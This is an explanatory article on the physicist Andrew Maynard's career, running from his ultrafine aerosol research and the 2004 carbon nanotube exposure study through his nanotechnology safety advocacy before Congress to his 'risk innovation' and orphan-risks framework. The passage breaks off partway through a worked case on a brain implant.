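# Andrew Maynard's career, from aerosol physics to risk innovation

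## Who is Andrew Maynard, and what did he study as an aerosol physicist?

Andrew Maynard is a British-born physicist who studies how societies handle the risks of new technologies. He trained as a specialist in aerosols, which are solid or liquid particles suspended in a gas, such as welding fume in workplace air. For almost thirteen years he measured them for government agencies, first in Britain and then in the United States. In 2005 he became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN), a policy project in Washington. He moved to university posts in 2010 and developed what he calls risk innovation, an approach that treats risk as a threat to something people value. His recent work includes artificial intelligence.

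The table's dates up to 2025 come from Maynard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) and match the résumé he put online during his Washington years (Maynard, 2008). Both are his own accounts. A short biography from the Council of Canadian Academies, *Andrew D. Maynard* (CCA, 2008), lists his employers in the same order up to 2008.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1987–1989 | Management trainee, Severn Trent Water, UK |
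| 1989–1992 | Doctoral student, Cavendish Laboratory, University of Cambridge |
| 1992–2000 | Scientific officer, then section head from 1998, Health and Safety Executive, UK |
| 2000–2005 | Senior fellow, then aerosols team leader from 2004, National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), US |
| 2005–2010 | Chief Science Advisor, PEN, Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, Washington |
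| 2010–2015 | Professor and director of the Risk Science Center, University of Michigan |
| 2015–2026 | Professor, School for the Future of Innovation in Society, Arizona State University |
| By August 2026 | Thunderbird School of Global Management, Arizona State University |

### The doctorate: catching and examining ultrafine particles

Maynard studied physics at the University of Birmingham from 1984 to 1987 and then spent two years at Severn Trent, a water company in the English Midlands. In 1989 he began a doctorate in aerosol physics at the Cavendish Laboratory, the physics department of the University of Cambridge.

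Sources give two titles for Maynard's thesis. His CV lists it as *Ultrafine aerosol particle collection and analysis*. MDWiki's biography, *Andrew D. Maynard*, lists it as *The collection and analytical electron microscopy of ultrafine aerosol particles*, with catalogue numbers from WorldCat (a shared library database) and EThOS (the British Library's register of doctoral theses). Maynard used the longer title in the reference list of a paper in 2000, so it is very probably the formal one. The year is less certain because the CV and MDWiki give 1992, but that reference list gives 1993.

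Maynard studied ultrafine particles, which are airborne particles smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They are usually an unintended by-product of a process such as burning diesel. Light microscopes cannot show them in any detail because a lens cannot resolve separations that small. *Overview of methods for analysing single ultrafine particles* (Maynard, 2000) gives the smallest separation a lens can resolve as 0.61λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. With a wavelength of 400 nanometres and an exceptionally good lens (NA of 1.6), the limit is about 150 nanometres.

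Electron microscopes resolve details smaller than a nanometre, but samples must meet strict requirements. In a transmission electron microscope, the beam passes through the specimen, so the particles have to sit on a carbon film a few nanometres thick, stretched over a metal grid 3 millimetres wide. They should also lie apart from one another and keep their airborne shape, which is easily lost. Maynard gave the example of diesel soot. Particles that other researchers had collected on a filter and washed off in water differed clearly in size and shape from particles they had caught directly.

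The usual ways of collecting particles all distort the sample. An impactor turns a fast air stream sharply so that the particles hit a surface. It works for particles as small as about 50 nanometres, but it can break them and piles them up in one spot. Electric fields are gentler, but many particles smaller than 20 nanometres carry no charge and so aren't collected. Diffusion, the random jostling of particles by gas molecules, works well for particles smaller than 10 nanometres but barely works for those larger than 20 or 30.

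Maynard's answer was thermophoresis, the drift of particles from warm gas towards cold. Gas molecules strike a particle harder on its warm side than on its cold side, which pushes it towards the cold. Particles of the same composition and smaller than about 100 nanometres drift at the same speed whatever their size, so the deposit keeps the original mix of sizes. Safety inspectors had used the principle for decades in the mid-twentieth century. Maynard built his own device with an even temperature gradient between two horizontal surfaces. It deposited particles from below 5 to nearly 1,000 nanometres in size uniformly and directly onto microscope grids. He and the Cambridge physicist L. M. Brown published a first account of it in 1991.

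The other half of the work was chemical analysis. A scanning transmission electron microscope sweeps a very narrow beam of electrons across the specimen. Some of them knock inner electrons out of the specimen's atoms, losing an amount of energy characteristic of the element they hit. Using electron energy loss spectroscopy, which records these losses, Maynard could estimate the composition of single particles as small as 5 nanometres. He could detect elements as light as oxygen when they made up 1 or 2 per cent of a particle's mass.

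He was frank about the drawbacks. The microscope needs a high vacuum, so volatile material has to be removed first, and the beam can damage what remains. The analysis is also slow, and the particles examined may be a small fraction of a per cent of the aerosol. Maynard argued that the effort was worthwhile because researchers must find out which properties of individual particles matter before they can choose a sensible routine measurement for the whole aerosol.

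### Measuring workplace air in Britain

In September 1992 Maynard joined the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, where he mostly researched more ordinary dust. Inspectors measure a worker's exposure with a personal sampler, a small device worn near the face that draws air through a filter. A good sampler collects the particles that the body would take in and no others.

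How far a particle gets into the body depends largely on its aerodynamic diameter. This is the diameter of a sphere with the density of water that would settle through air at the same speed. Baron, Maynard and Foley, in *Evaluation of Aerosol Release During the Handling of Unrefined Single Walled Carbon Nanotube Material*, a NIOSH report revised in 2003, set out the three conventions that samplers follow:

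- inhalable dust, smaller than about 100 micrometres, can enter the nose and mouth;
- thoracic dust, smaller than about 10 micrometres, can pass into the airways of the chest;
- respirable dust, smaller than about 4 micrometres, can reach the alveoli, where the lungs exchange gas with the blood.

One of Maynard's British studies, published with three colleagues in 1997, measured short-term exposure to soluble platinum in the platinum industry. Soluble platinum salts can sensitise the airways and cause asthma, so brief peaks in exposure are a concern as well as the average over a shift. Peaks are hard to measure because a sampler that runs for a few minutes collects very little dust for the laboratory to detect. Maynard and his colleagues P. E. J. Baldwin and C. Northage also investigated short sampling periods in pig farms and bakeries, where they weighed the dust.

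Baldwin and Maynard followed this in 1998 with a survey of wind speeds in indoor workplaces. Wind speed affects how accurately a sampler measures what people inhale. A large particle has too much inertia to follow air that turns sharply into a nostril or an inlet, so the share that gets in depends on how fast the air is moving past. A sampler that imitates the nose well in a brisk wind tunnel may imitate it poorly in a quiet room. Maynard's résumé lists two follow-up papers from 1999, written with Baldwin and others, on how people and samplers take in particles when the air hardly moves.

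### Why mass alone can mislead

All this work relied on weighing, or on chemical analysis that also yields a mass. For ultrafine particles, mass can be a poor guide. Suppose a solid sphere 10 micrometres across is divided into spheres of 100 nanometres, a hundredth of the diameter. Volume scales with the cube of the diameter, so there are 100³, or one million, small spheres. Surface area scales with the square, so each has 1/10,000 of the original surface area. Together they have the same mass as the original sphere but 100 times the surface area.

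| | One 10-micrometre sphere | The same material as 100-nanometre spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Total mass, at the density of water | 0.52 nanograms | 0.52 nanograms |
| Total surface area | 314 square micrometres | 31,400 square micrometres |

Weighing the particles collected on a filter gives the same reading in both cases. If the body reacts to the particles' surface area, that reading misses a hundredfold difference. The opposite error is also possible, because a few large particles can outweigh an enormous number of small ones.

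Animal experiments suggested that the difference was real. In his NASA talk *Nanotechnology Overview and Relevance to Occupational Health*, Maynard (2005) used results from the toxicologist Günter Oberdörster, who had placed titanium dioxide in the lungs of rats and measured the inflammation. One batch had particles about 25 nanometres across, the other about 250. The rats received the particles in liquid, whereas workers inhale dust from the air. Gram for gram, the finer particles caused much more inflammation. When Maynard plotted the same results against surface area, the two batches fell roughly on a single curve.

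Surface area alone does not determine how inflammatory a dust is, however. *Airborne nanostructured particles and occupational health* (Maynard and Kuempel, 2005) compared titanium dioxide and barium sulphate with crystalline silica, the dust that causes silicosis. Silica was far more inflammatory for the same surface area, so surface chemistry matters too. Maynard also showed this comparison at NASA.

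Safety officers therefore had no obvious choice of instrument. Mass measurements could be compared with decades of records but might be insensitive or irrelevant. Counting particles was fairly simple, but it was hard to distinguish dust from the process from particles already in the room. Measuring the full range of sizes was informative but often impractical. Much of Maynard's research at NIOSH focused on the remaining option, measuring surface area. He tested diffusion chargers, which let ions attach to particles and then measure the particles' charge. This charge rises with the exposed surface area. In 2003 he also published a method for estimating surface area from combined number and mass readings.

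### Carbon nanotubes and the 2004 handling study

Maynard moved to NIOSH in Cincinnati in January 2000. The institute does research and recommends protective measures but does not enforce them. There he began to work on engineered nanomaterials, which manufacturers make with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres to give them new properties.

Carbon nanotubes were among the most promising nanomaterials. A nanotube is a hollow cylinder of carbon atoms. The single-walled kind has a wall one atom thick and is about 1.5 nanometres wide, though it may be many micrometres long. Nanotubes are very strong, and some conduct electricity well. They were also long, thin and probably slow to dissolve in the lungs, which reminded toxicologists of asbestos. In raw nanotube material, the tubes cling together in ropes 20 to 50 nanometres thick, and the ropes tangle into clumps with other carbon and with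 particles of iron or nickel, the catalysts used in production. The metal can make up 30 per cent of the mass.

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard, which is the capacity to harm, exposure, which is contact with the hazard, and risk, which is the chance and severity of harm that result from both. Maynard, Baron and colleagues (2004) studied exposure in *Exposure to Carbon Nanotube Material*, looking at how much unrefined single-walled carbon nanotube material gets into the air and onto people's hands when they handle it.

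They tested the products of two processes. Laser ablation, in which a laser vaporises a plug of carbon and catalyst, produces a compact powder. The high-pressure carbon monoxide process, or HiPCO, produces a fluffy mat that weighs about a gram per litre.

In the laboratory, the team shook small samples in a tube, passed filtered air through it, and measured the particles that came out, from 4 nanometres to 20 micrometres. The laser product was so compact that it released no measurable particles until the team added bronze beads to break it up. The HiPCO material released particles without the beads, and at the strongest shaking some were smaller than 10 nanometres. The researchers could not tell whether these were nanotubes, catalyst or other carbon. Both materials released about a hundredth as many particles as a similar volume of fumed alumina, a fluffy industrial powder used for comparison.

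The team observed four workplace handling operations in Houston, at NASA's Johnson Space Center, Rice University and the company Carbon Nanotechnologies Inc. (CNI). At each site they put up a plastic tent and blew in filtered air until the count fell from several thousand particles per cubic centimetre to below 50, so that ordinary dust would not hide the effect of the handling. Inside the tent, a worker removed the nanotube material from its container or, at Rice, poured it between two buckets. Filters on the worker's clothing collected airborne material for roughly half an hour, and cotton gloves worn over the usual rubber ones collected what reached the hands. The team measured the iron and nickel on the filters and gloves, and assumed that these metals made up 30 per cent of the nanotube material.

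| Site and process | Estimated material in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Estimated deposit per glove (milligrams) |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, laser ablation | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| CNI, laser ablation | 10 | 0.9 |
| Rice, HiPCO | 36 | 3.7 |
| CNI, HiPCO | 53 | 6.0 |

The particle counters gave similar results. At each site, the number of fine particles fell while the worker handled the material. It rose steeply during clean-up at three of the four sites, and at two of these a vacuum cleaner was running inside the tent. Baron and colleagues put the increase at between a thousand and ten thousand times. The vacuum cleaners may have blown nanotube fragments through poor or badly fitted filters, or the particles may have come from their electric motors. The measurements could not distinguish between these explanations.

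The air figures are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Filters that had sampled no air carried an average of 1.89 micrograms of iron, almost the same as the 1.91 micrograms that the team attributed to airborne material at the site with the highest reading. Nickel is a better check at that site because the blank filters held hardly any, and it led to nearly the same estimate. The Rice figure is based on iron alone. In the NIOSH report, the researchers wrote that "the confidence level in these results is poor", but maintained that concentrations were clearly low.

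Large clumps, which the team saw floating in a cloud inside the tent at CNI, complicate the figures further. A HiPCO clump 3 millimetres across would weigh about 14 micrograms, twice the estimated nanotube material on the most heavily loaded filter, so one or two smaller clumps could account for the whole reading. A 3-millimetre clump is so light that it settles like a water droplet of about 95 micrometres. It could lodge in the nose or mouth but would not reach the deep lung, so the respirable amount was probably well below 53 micrograms.

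The measurements in the tents may also have underestimated the release. The counter could not detect particles smaller than 10 nanometres, and hard shaking in the laboratory had released some that small. The workers also moved slowly and took care not to disturb the material. Four short sessions of such handling cannot represent a factory, and Maynard and colleagues expected more energetic processes to release more.

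The study's firmest result was that skin contact is a route of exposure, which a survey of the air alone would have missed. Most gloves were visibly dirty, mainly on the palms and the inner sides of the fingers, and the deposits were measured in milligrams, while the air samples were measured in micrograms. Cotton probably holds more material than bare skin would, so the glove figures are likely to overstate skin exposure.

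The study could not establish whether any of this was dangerous. The team did not examine anyone's health, and "very low" was a comparison with other dusts, since nobody knew what concentration would be safe. As a precaution, NIOSH advised handling the material in sealed enclosures, covering the skin, wearing a full-face respirator with a high-efficiency filter, and using only vacuum cleaners with properly fitted filters. The report also warned against applying the findings to multi-walled nanotubes, which are stiffer and do not form ropes in the same way. Maynard co-authored a mouse study of multi-walled nanotubes in 2008.

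Separate experiments, led by the NIOSH toxicologist Anna Shvedova with Maynard as a co-author, tested whether nanotubes were harmful. In 2003 the group reported signs of oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage, in human skin cells exposed to unrefined nanotubes. In 2005 they reported inflammation and scarring in the lungs of mice that had drawn in a liquid dose of the material. These results were a reason to prevent exposure, but they did not establish the level of risk for the workers in Houston, because nobody had yet connected the doses in cells and mice to the amounts a person might inhale or touch.

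### A coordinating role in Washington

Questions like these involved several agencies, and in 2004 Maynard began helping to coordinate their work. He represented NIOSH on the subcommittee that runs the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the programme that coordinates nanotechnology research across US federal agencies. In 2004 and 2005 he also co-chaired the subcommittee's Nanotechnology Environmental and Health Implications (NEHI) working group. He co-chaired the first international symposium on nanotechnology and occupational health, held in Buxton, England, in 2004.

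In his CV, Maynard describes himself in this period as "co-leading the US federal government's strategic initiatives around nanotechnology safety". That is a fair description, but the post did not give him authority over the agencies. In a working group of this kind, officials compare plans and find gaps, while each agency keeps its own budget and legal powers. Maynard left NIOSH on 8 July 2005 and started at PEN, outside government, on 15 August.

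## How did he become a public adviser on nanotechnology safety?

Maynard joined the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN) in August 2005, four months after it began. Its founders were the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US charity, and the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy institute that Congress established in 1968. PEN's task was to help companies, officials and citizens anticipate and deal with any harm that nanotechnology might do to people or the environment. The Wilson Center's 2005 announcement of his appointment, *Two U.S. Government Experts to Join Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies*, lists an initial term of two years and a budget of $3 million for the project. PEN continued beyond that term, and Maynard stayed until March 2010, when he left for the University of Michigan.

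PEN published reports and data but could not regulate products or direct federal research. As its science adviser, Maynard explained the science to the people who made decisions. He wrote reports, briefed officials and companies, testified to Congress and gave interviews. His CV from this period mentions more than 200 invited talks (Maynard, 2009). From 2006 to 2009 he also belonged to a technical group that advised the President's science council on nanotechnology.

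Two public databases supported this work. One listed consumer products whose makers claimed they used nanotechnology. It had nearly 300 products in September 2006 and more than 600 by April 2008. Because PEN relied on the makers' claims, the list missed some products and included others that many people would not call nanotechnology. The second database listed research projects that might help explain the risks, and rated the relevance of each.

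By 2009 Maynard was also science adviser to the Wilson Center's Synthetic Biology Project, which dealt with the design of new biological parts and organisms. This seems to have been a smaller part of his public work, since all the testimony and government briefings in his CV from that year concern nanotechnology.

### The case he made to Congress

In October 2005 Maynard wrote a column, *Nanotechnology*, for the Wilson Center's newsletter, calling for more research into the technology's possible harm and for countries to share the work. Over the next three years he turned this into a detailed proposal for the federal government. He testified to House science committees in September 2006, October 2007 and April 2008. In January 2007 he also spoke at a public meeting of the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which supports the NNI.

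Maynard told the committee in 2008 that a kitchen knife and a frying pan are both mostly iron but cause harm in different ways because they have different shapes. The shape of a nanomaterial matters too, although it is invisible to the naked eye. In *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology*, Maynard (2007) criticised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for overlooking this. The agency had proposed to treat the nanoscale form of a listed chemical as the same substance, rather than a new one, if its molecules were the same.

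He then argued that federal research did not match the ways in which people were meeting these materials. The House Committee on Science's *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology* (2006), the record of the September hearing, includes two comparisons that he drew from PEN's databases:

- Most research on the risks of particular materials concerned carbon. Carbon accounted for 34 per cent of the products in the comparison, silver for 30 per cent, and silica and metal oxides for the remaining 36 per cent.
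- Twenty-four projects examined effects on the lungs, but none specifically examined the gut, although companies were already selling nanoscale food supplements.

Maynard called the first comparison "very subjective". He was right, because a count of products does not measure how much material they contain or release. The lack of research on the gut was stronger evidence of a gap.

In his comments to the coordination office, *Research Needs and Priorities Related to the Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects*, Maynard (2007) used one of those supplements to show what a research plan should cover. Opening a bottle of the powder released a visible plume. He asked how much of it a person would inhale and how anyone could measure that, whether powder on the hands would pass through the skin, what the particles would do in the gut, and where they would go after someone poured the rest down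 the drain.

This was partly a reply to Arden Bement, director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Bement had told the 2006 hearing that the field was too complex for any small group to identify all the risks and set out a plan. Maynard agreed that some questions were hard and that no one had yet thought of others, but he thought the obvious ones were enough to start planning with.

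Maynard argued that good individual projects would not add up to a plan. He compared the government to a man who hires twenty of the best builders in America to build a mansion, but no architect. On the morning of the 2006 hearing, the interagency working group that Maynard had once co-chaired published a list of 75 research needs. The group took eleven months to cut the list to 25. Maynard found that the shorter list largely agreed with PEN's priorities, but complained that many items were so broad that agencies could address them without making nanotechnology any safer. He wanted planners to start with the information that regulators and companies needed, then work back to the experiments, deadlines and budgets.

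### Who should lead, and how much money

In 2006 Maynard told the House Committee on Science that a new interagency group should set the research agenda and have the authority to ensure that agencies received money for it. Under his proposal, agencies with a duty to protect health or the environment, such as NIOSH and the EPA, would lead the targeted research, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would regularly review the priorities. By October 2007 he also wanted one person to oversee both research and regulation. He drew on his experience as co-chair, when able officials had made little progress because they had too little time for the work.

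This part of the proposal was contentious because the agencies in the NNI controlled their own budgets. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, wrote in its audit *Nanotechnology* (2008) that a top-down approach was generally inconsistent with how the government had historically set research priorities and might be difficult to implement. It judged the existing coordination "generally effective", based partly on interviews with the officials who took part in it. Maynard thought that sharing information could not replace leadership, and that money had to move from agencies with plenty of it to those that needed it.

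He first asked for at least $100 million over two years, based on his estimate of the cost of the most urgent research, such as measuring exposure, testing toxicity and controlling releases. In 2007 he again proposed $50 million a year for targeted work, and added exploratory research that might reveal risks nobody had thought of. He proposed a total of 10 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology research, or about $145 million in 2008. The government had requested $58.6 million for that year, with 49 per cent going to NSF and only 8 per cent to NIOSH.

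A costed list supported the $50 million figure, but Maynard called the 10 per cent a rule of thumb and said that nobody could put a firm figure on exploratory research. The NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told the 2008 hearing that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate, but that a research plan should determine the actual amounts.

He also asked for $10 million a year for five years, half from government and half from industry, to answer questions too general for a single company. The public would find it hard to trust research that companies controlled, so he wanted an independent body to choose and review the projects. One of his models was the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. It hires researchers on contracts instead of giving them grants, can stop projects that fall below its standards, and publishes both positive and negative results.

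### Five challenges with deadlines

In November 2006 Maynard and thirteen other scientists published "Safe handling of nanotechnology" in *Nature*. They set the whole research community five challenges, each with a deadline:

| Challenge | Deadline from 2006 |
|---|---|
| Instruments to measure people's exposure to nanomaterials in air and water | 3 to 10 years |
| Tested methods for evaluating toxicity | 5 to 15 years |
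| Models to predict effects on health and the environment | 10 years |
| Ways to assess a material's effects from manufacture to disposal | 5 years |
| Strategic programmes of research focused on risk | 12 months |

The deadline for organising the research came first because the other four tasks depended on it. Maynard told the coordination office that the challenges could serve as the foundation for a research plan but were not a complete one.

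### Do long nanotubes behave like asbestos?

Maynard also worked with Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and others on a pilot study, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008, that tested whether long carbon nanotubes had the same effect as long asbestos fibres. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs and abdominal organs. Long fibres are especially dangerous because the immune cells that clear particles cannot fully engulf them.

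The team compared four samples of multi-walled nanotubes, two with many long, fairly straight fibres and two with short or tangled ones. For comparison, they used long and short fibres of brown asbestos, and carbon black, which consists of tiny non-fibrous carbon particles. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavities of mice and examined the animals after 24 hours or seven days.

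The long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clusters of immune cells around material that the body cannot remove. The short or tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon black caused little or no such reaction. Length and shape therefore mattered more than the material being carbon, which supported Maynard's argument that regulators should not judge nanomaterials by chemistry alone.

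The experiment tested hazard but did not measure exposure or risk. Injection put the whole dose against the sensitive lining. In a workplace, fibres would first have to become airborne, reach the deep lung, escape the lung's clearance mechanisms and travel to the lining around the lung in sufficient numbers. The study also lasted only seven days, so it could not show whether the inflammation would lead to cancer.

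In a later study, reported in 2009, Ryman-Rasmussen and colleagues had mice inhale multi-walled nanotubes for six hours at 30 milligrams per cubic metre. Some of the nanotubes reached the tissue just beneath the lung's outer lining, and scarring followed within weeks. The team saw no such effects at 1 milligram per cubic metre.

In 2016, Kasai and colleagues published a two-year study of rats exposed to MWNT-7, a stiff multi-walled nanotube. Lung cancer increased in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre and in both sexes at 2 milligrams, but no rat developed mesothelioma of the lung lining. The lower concentration is about four times the highest airborne estimate in Maynard's 2004 handling study, but that study involved single-walled nanotubes and sessions of about half an hour.

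In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWNT-7, a carbon nanotube, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It relied on animal evidence because it had no human cancer studies, and it found too little evidence to classify other carbon nanotubes. The classification supported the concern about long, stiff nanotubes, but the danger to workers still depends on the type of nanotube and how much they inhale.

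### The dispute over federal spending

In 2006 Maynard told the House Committee on Science that federal agencies were spending about $11 million a year on research highly relevant to nanotechnology's risks, compared with the official estimate of $38.5 million. The two figures covered slightly different periods, but he argued that this could not explain the gap.

Most of the difference came from the counting rules. PEN rated a project as highly relevant if it specifically aimed to understand nanotechnology's risks, for example by evaluating ways to measure nanoparticles in workplaces. It used a wider category for projects that might provide some information about risk, such as work on controlling welding fumes. With those included, PEN's total for 2005 rose above $30 million, close to the official figure.

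The NNI's rule required a project's "primary purpose" to be understanding and addressing risks to health and the environment. Its wording resembles PEN's stricter category, but the agencies applied it loosely. NSF accounted for 56 per cent of the official total in 2006. Bement told the 2006 hearing that NSF's environmental, health and safety budget covered both the "implications and applications" of nanomaterials. He defended the agency's emphasis on basic research, arguing that regulators would need such research to develop sound standards.

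The figures for 2006 allow a closer comparison:

| Count for 2006 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| PEN: highly relevant projects on the NNI's list | 13 |
| PEN: the same, with relevant projects the NNI had missed | about 20 |
| NNI: projects with risk as their primary purpose | 37.7 |
| NNI's primary-purpose count, less the projects GAO rejected | about 30 |
| NNI: wider list in its 2008 research strategy | 68 |

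The $68 million covered 246 projects, 62 of which PEN rated as highly relevant. Maynard told Congress in April 2008 that the NNI was right to list all 246, but that the total was misleading because the NNI did not separate the projects by relevance or give the funding for each. He contrasted the $13 million with an estimated $24 million in Europe.

GAO independently checked the smaller official figure. Its auditors examined 119 projects at the five agencies that accounted for 96 per cent of the reported money, and found that 22 projects, worth about $7 million, were not primarily about risk. Many of these explored ways to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Agency officials said they had put these projects under safety because no other category fitted better. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy generally agreed with the findings and promised to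 review how agencies followed the reporting guidance.

The audit supported Maynard's complaint that the official figure was too high, but it did not support a figure as low as $13 million. GAO also found relevant work that the NNI had left out, such as research on drug delivery that would show how nanomaterials interact with cells. PEN's clearest advantage was that it published its list of projects, so anyone could challenge its ratings.

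### The federal strategy and what changed

The NNI published its strategy for safety research in early 2008, and the National Academies convened a panel to review it. The panel's main conclusion, which Maynard quoted in a set of slides titled *Small Science; Small Politics*, was that the document "does not describe a strategy for nano-risk research". The document lacked clear objectives, a full assessment of existing knowledge, a way to measure progress and an estimate of the resources needed. The panel also wanted advice from a wider range of people.

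Maynard had made almost all these criticisms in October 2007. The review added the authority of an expert panel, but it did not independently confirm his views, because he was a member. Other reviewers had been more favorable that spring. GAO had called the planning process reasonable, though the work was unfinished and GAO did not assess the scientific merit of the priorities. The President's science advisers saw considerable progress in the amount and coordination of safety research.

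A later GAO audit found that reported spending on risk research grew from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. The 2010 figure was about 5 per cent of federal nanotechnology funding, half the share Maynard had proposed. The counting problem persisted, since 18 per cent of the 2010 projects the auditors reviewed were not clearly aimed at risk.

Congress did not enact the reforms he had supported in 2008. The House Science Committee Democrats' *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act* (2008) summarises a bill that would have required the NNI's plan to include objectives, timeframes and measures of progress. It also called for a safety research coordinator and a public database of projects. The House passed the bill in June 2008, but the Senate did not. The NNI replaced its safety research strategy in 2011.

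Maynard was one of several people pressing for these changes. On the day Maynard testified in 2006, Representative Bart Gordon, the committee's senior Democrat, also called for a prioritised federal plan, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Consumers Deserve Plan Ensuring Safety of Nanomaterials* (2006). PEN's own contribution is easier to trace in the accounting, since GAO cited the Wilson Center's doubts about the official figures as background to its audit. Maynard also told Congress in 2008 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was building an international research database from PEN's inventory.

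## What is risk innovation, and how did he come to it?

In April 2010 Maynard left Washington for the University of Michigan, where he directed the Risk Science Center until July 2015. The centre, part of the School of Public Health, worked on using evidence about health risks to inform decisions. According to Maynard's CV, he became the Charles and Rita Gelman Professor of Risk Science in September 2010 and chaired the Department of Environmental Health Sciences from June 2012 to November 2014. He also continued to work on nanotechnology, and from 2010 to 2013 sat on a National Academies committee that drew up a research strategy for nanomaterial safety, the kind of plan he had called for in Congress.

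In 2012 he started Risk Bites, a YouTube channel of short, hand-drawn cartoons about understanding risk. It was an experiment in reaching "casual learners", his term for people who look something up out of curiosity. The Society of Toxicology gave him its Public Communications Award in 2015, and in 2021 he published a paper advising other academics on how to use YouTube. According to his CV, some of the videos are among the top-ranked on YouTube in areas such as nanotechnology and epidemiology. High rankings are a sign that people can find the videos, but they do not measure whether viewers judge risks better afterwards.

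Risk innovation also has its roots in Michigan. In Arizona State University's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020), Maynard traced the idea to his work with students who were starting businesses. Many of the risks they faced were social or political, and he decided the students needed a completely new set of tools.

### The lab and the Nexus

Maynard joined Arizona State University in August 2015 as a professor in the School for the Future of Innovation in Society and director of the Risk Innovation Lab. The university had just founded the school to study how technology and society shape each other, and how people might steer innovation towards futures they want.

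The Risk Innovation Lab defined risk innovation on its website as an approach that produces new knowledge about risk and turns it into "products, tools, or practices" that protect and increase value. By that definition, a new theory of risk counts as risk innovation only if someone can use it.

Most of the practical tools came from a programme that Maynard's school ran with the university's entrepreneurship institute. It began in 2017 as the Risk Innovation Accelerator and later became the Risk Innovation Nexus. Maynard's 2020 essay dates the new name to 2019, but his CV lists him as director of the Nexus from August 2018. The staff made worksheets, cards and videos, trained teams, and advised organisations. By November 2020 the seed funding was running out. Arizona State University's programme page, *Risk Innovation Nexus*, describes the work in the past tense, but Maynard's CV still listed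 him as director of both the lab and the Nexus in December 2025.

### Risk as a threat to value

Maynard made his case for risk innovation in 2015, in a *Nature Nanotechnology* commentary and a seminar hosted by the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), both titled "Why we need risk innovation". CSPO's summary of the seminar, *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), calls many of the tools for managing new risks "hopelessly outdated". Regulators already found gene editing and artificial intelligence hard to deal with separately, but Maynard was more worried about combinations of technologies. One of his examples was software that helps design organisms, used with gene editing that people can order online.

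Maynard (2016) explained the idea more fully in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of technology innovation*, an essay for the World Economic Forum. Regulators write rules for the products they know, such as medical devices that do not communicate, and then try to fit new products into those rules. Maynard proposed that people who manage risk should learn from entrepreneurs instead. An innovation is usually defined as something that creates value that someone will pay for, so he treated risk as a threat to value. He replaced the entrepreneur's paying customers with anyone who has something to lose and would invest in protecting it.

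Value in this sense includes health, money and property, which conventional assessments already cover. It also includes less tangible things such as dignity, professional standing, cultural identity and deeply held beliefs. Maynard warned readers not to confuse value, which is whatever a person has and wants to keep, with "values" such as moral principles, although a belief can be both.

A nanotube factory illustrates how risk innovation differs from his earlier work. A conventional assessment covers the hazard of the material and the workers' exposure to it. A manager using risk innovation would also consider whether workers trust the company to tell them the results, and whether customers might refuse a product that reminds them of asbestos. Either of these threats could close the factory, even though they can't be measured like the concentration of particles in the air.

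Maynard developed the argument with Marissa Scragg, a colleague at Arizona State, in *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* (2019). They described how a threat to other people can also harm the company responsible for it. If a product threatens people's privacy, or they believe it does, they may turn against it, so the company loses their trust and fewer people adopt the product. Employees can react similarly, and a firm that takes on military work without consulting them may lose skilled staff.

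The evidence for this chain is mostly anecdotal. Maynard and Scragg acknowledged that nobody had good figures on how such risks affect innovation. They cited Facebook, Google and Amazon as companies in trouble for overlooking social expectations, and warned that disregarding the public can quickly shut a business down. But all three companies remained highly profitable through their controversies, so they are poor examples of that danger. Producers of genetically modified crops, whom they also mentioned, are better examples because public opposition kept their products out of some markets.

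### Eighteen orphan risks

Maynard calls the risks that companies tend to miss "orphan risks". They are hard to measure and easy to ignore, often because nobody in the organisation clearly owns them. He addressed investors as well as founders in a 2018 essay, "It's time for tech startups and their funders to take 'orphan risks' seriously". The Nexus worked with a list of 18 in three groups:

| Group | Orphan risks |
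|---|---|
| Social and ethical factors | Ethics; perception; privacy; social justice and equity; social trends; worldview |
| Unintended consequences of emerging technologies | Black swan events; co-opted technology; health and environment; intergenerational impacts; loss of agency; product lifecycle |
| Organisations and systems | Bad actors; geopolitics; governance and regulation; organisational values and culture; reputation and trust; standards |

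A black swan event is very unlikely but has a large impact. Technology is co-opted when people use it in ways that undermine its maker's intentions. Loss of agency means that a product or business practice reduces people's control over their own affairs. Bad actors are other businesses whose unethical or harmful conduct can ruin the reputation of a whole technology.

The team chose the 18 risks by looking at the difficulties that start-ups face. It left out most risks for which good methods already exist, including cyber security. It never meant the list to be complete, and hype, for instance, has no entry of its own.

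Users could start from a set of question cards. Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020) gives the example of a card for a business considering how changing rules and norms on personal data might affect it. The card points to six orphan risks: governance and regulation, standards, reputation and trust, privacy, social trends, and loss of agency. A founder who had thought of data protection only as a legal matter could then consider the other five.

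### A worked case: Neuralink's brain implant

The Nexus's basic tool was the Risk Innovation Planner, a two-page online worksheet that takes an hour or two. Users go through four steps:

1. List what matters most to the enterprise, its investors, its customers and the communities it affects.
2. Match each of these areas of value with the orphan risks that could threaten it.
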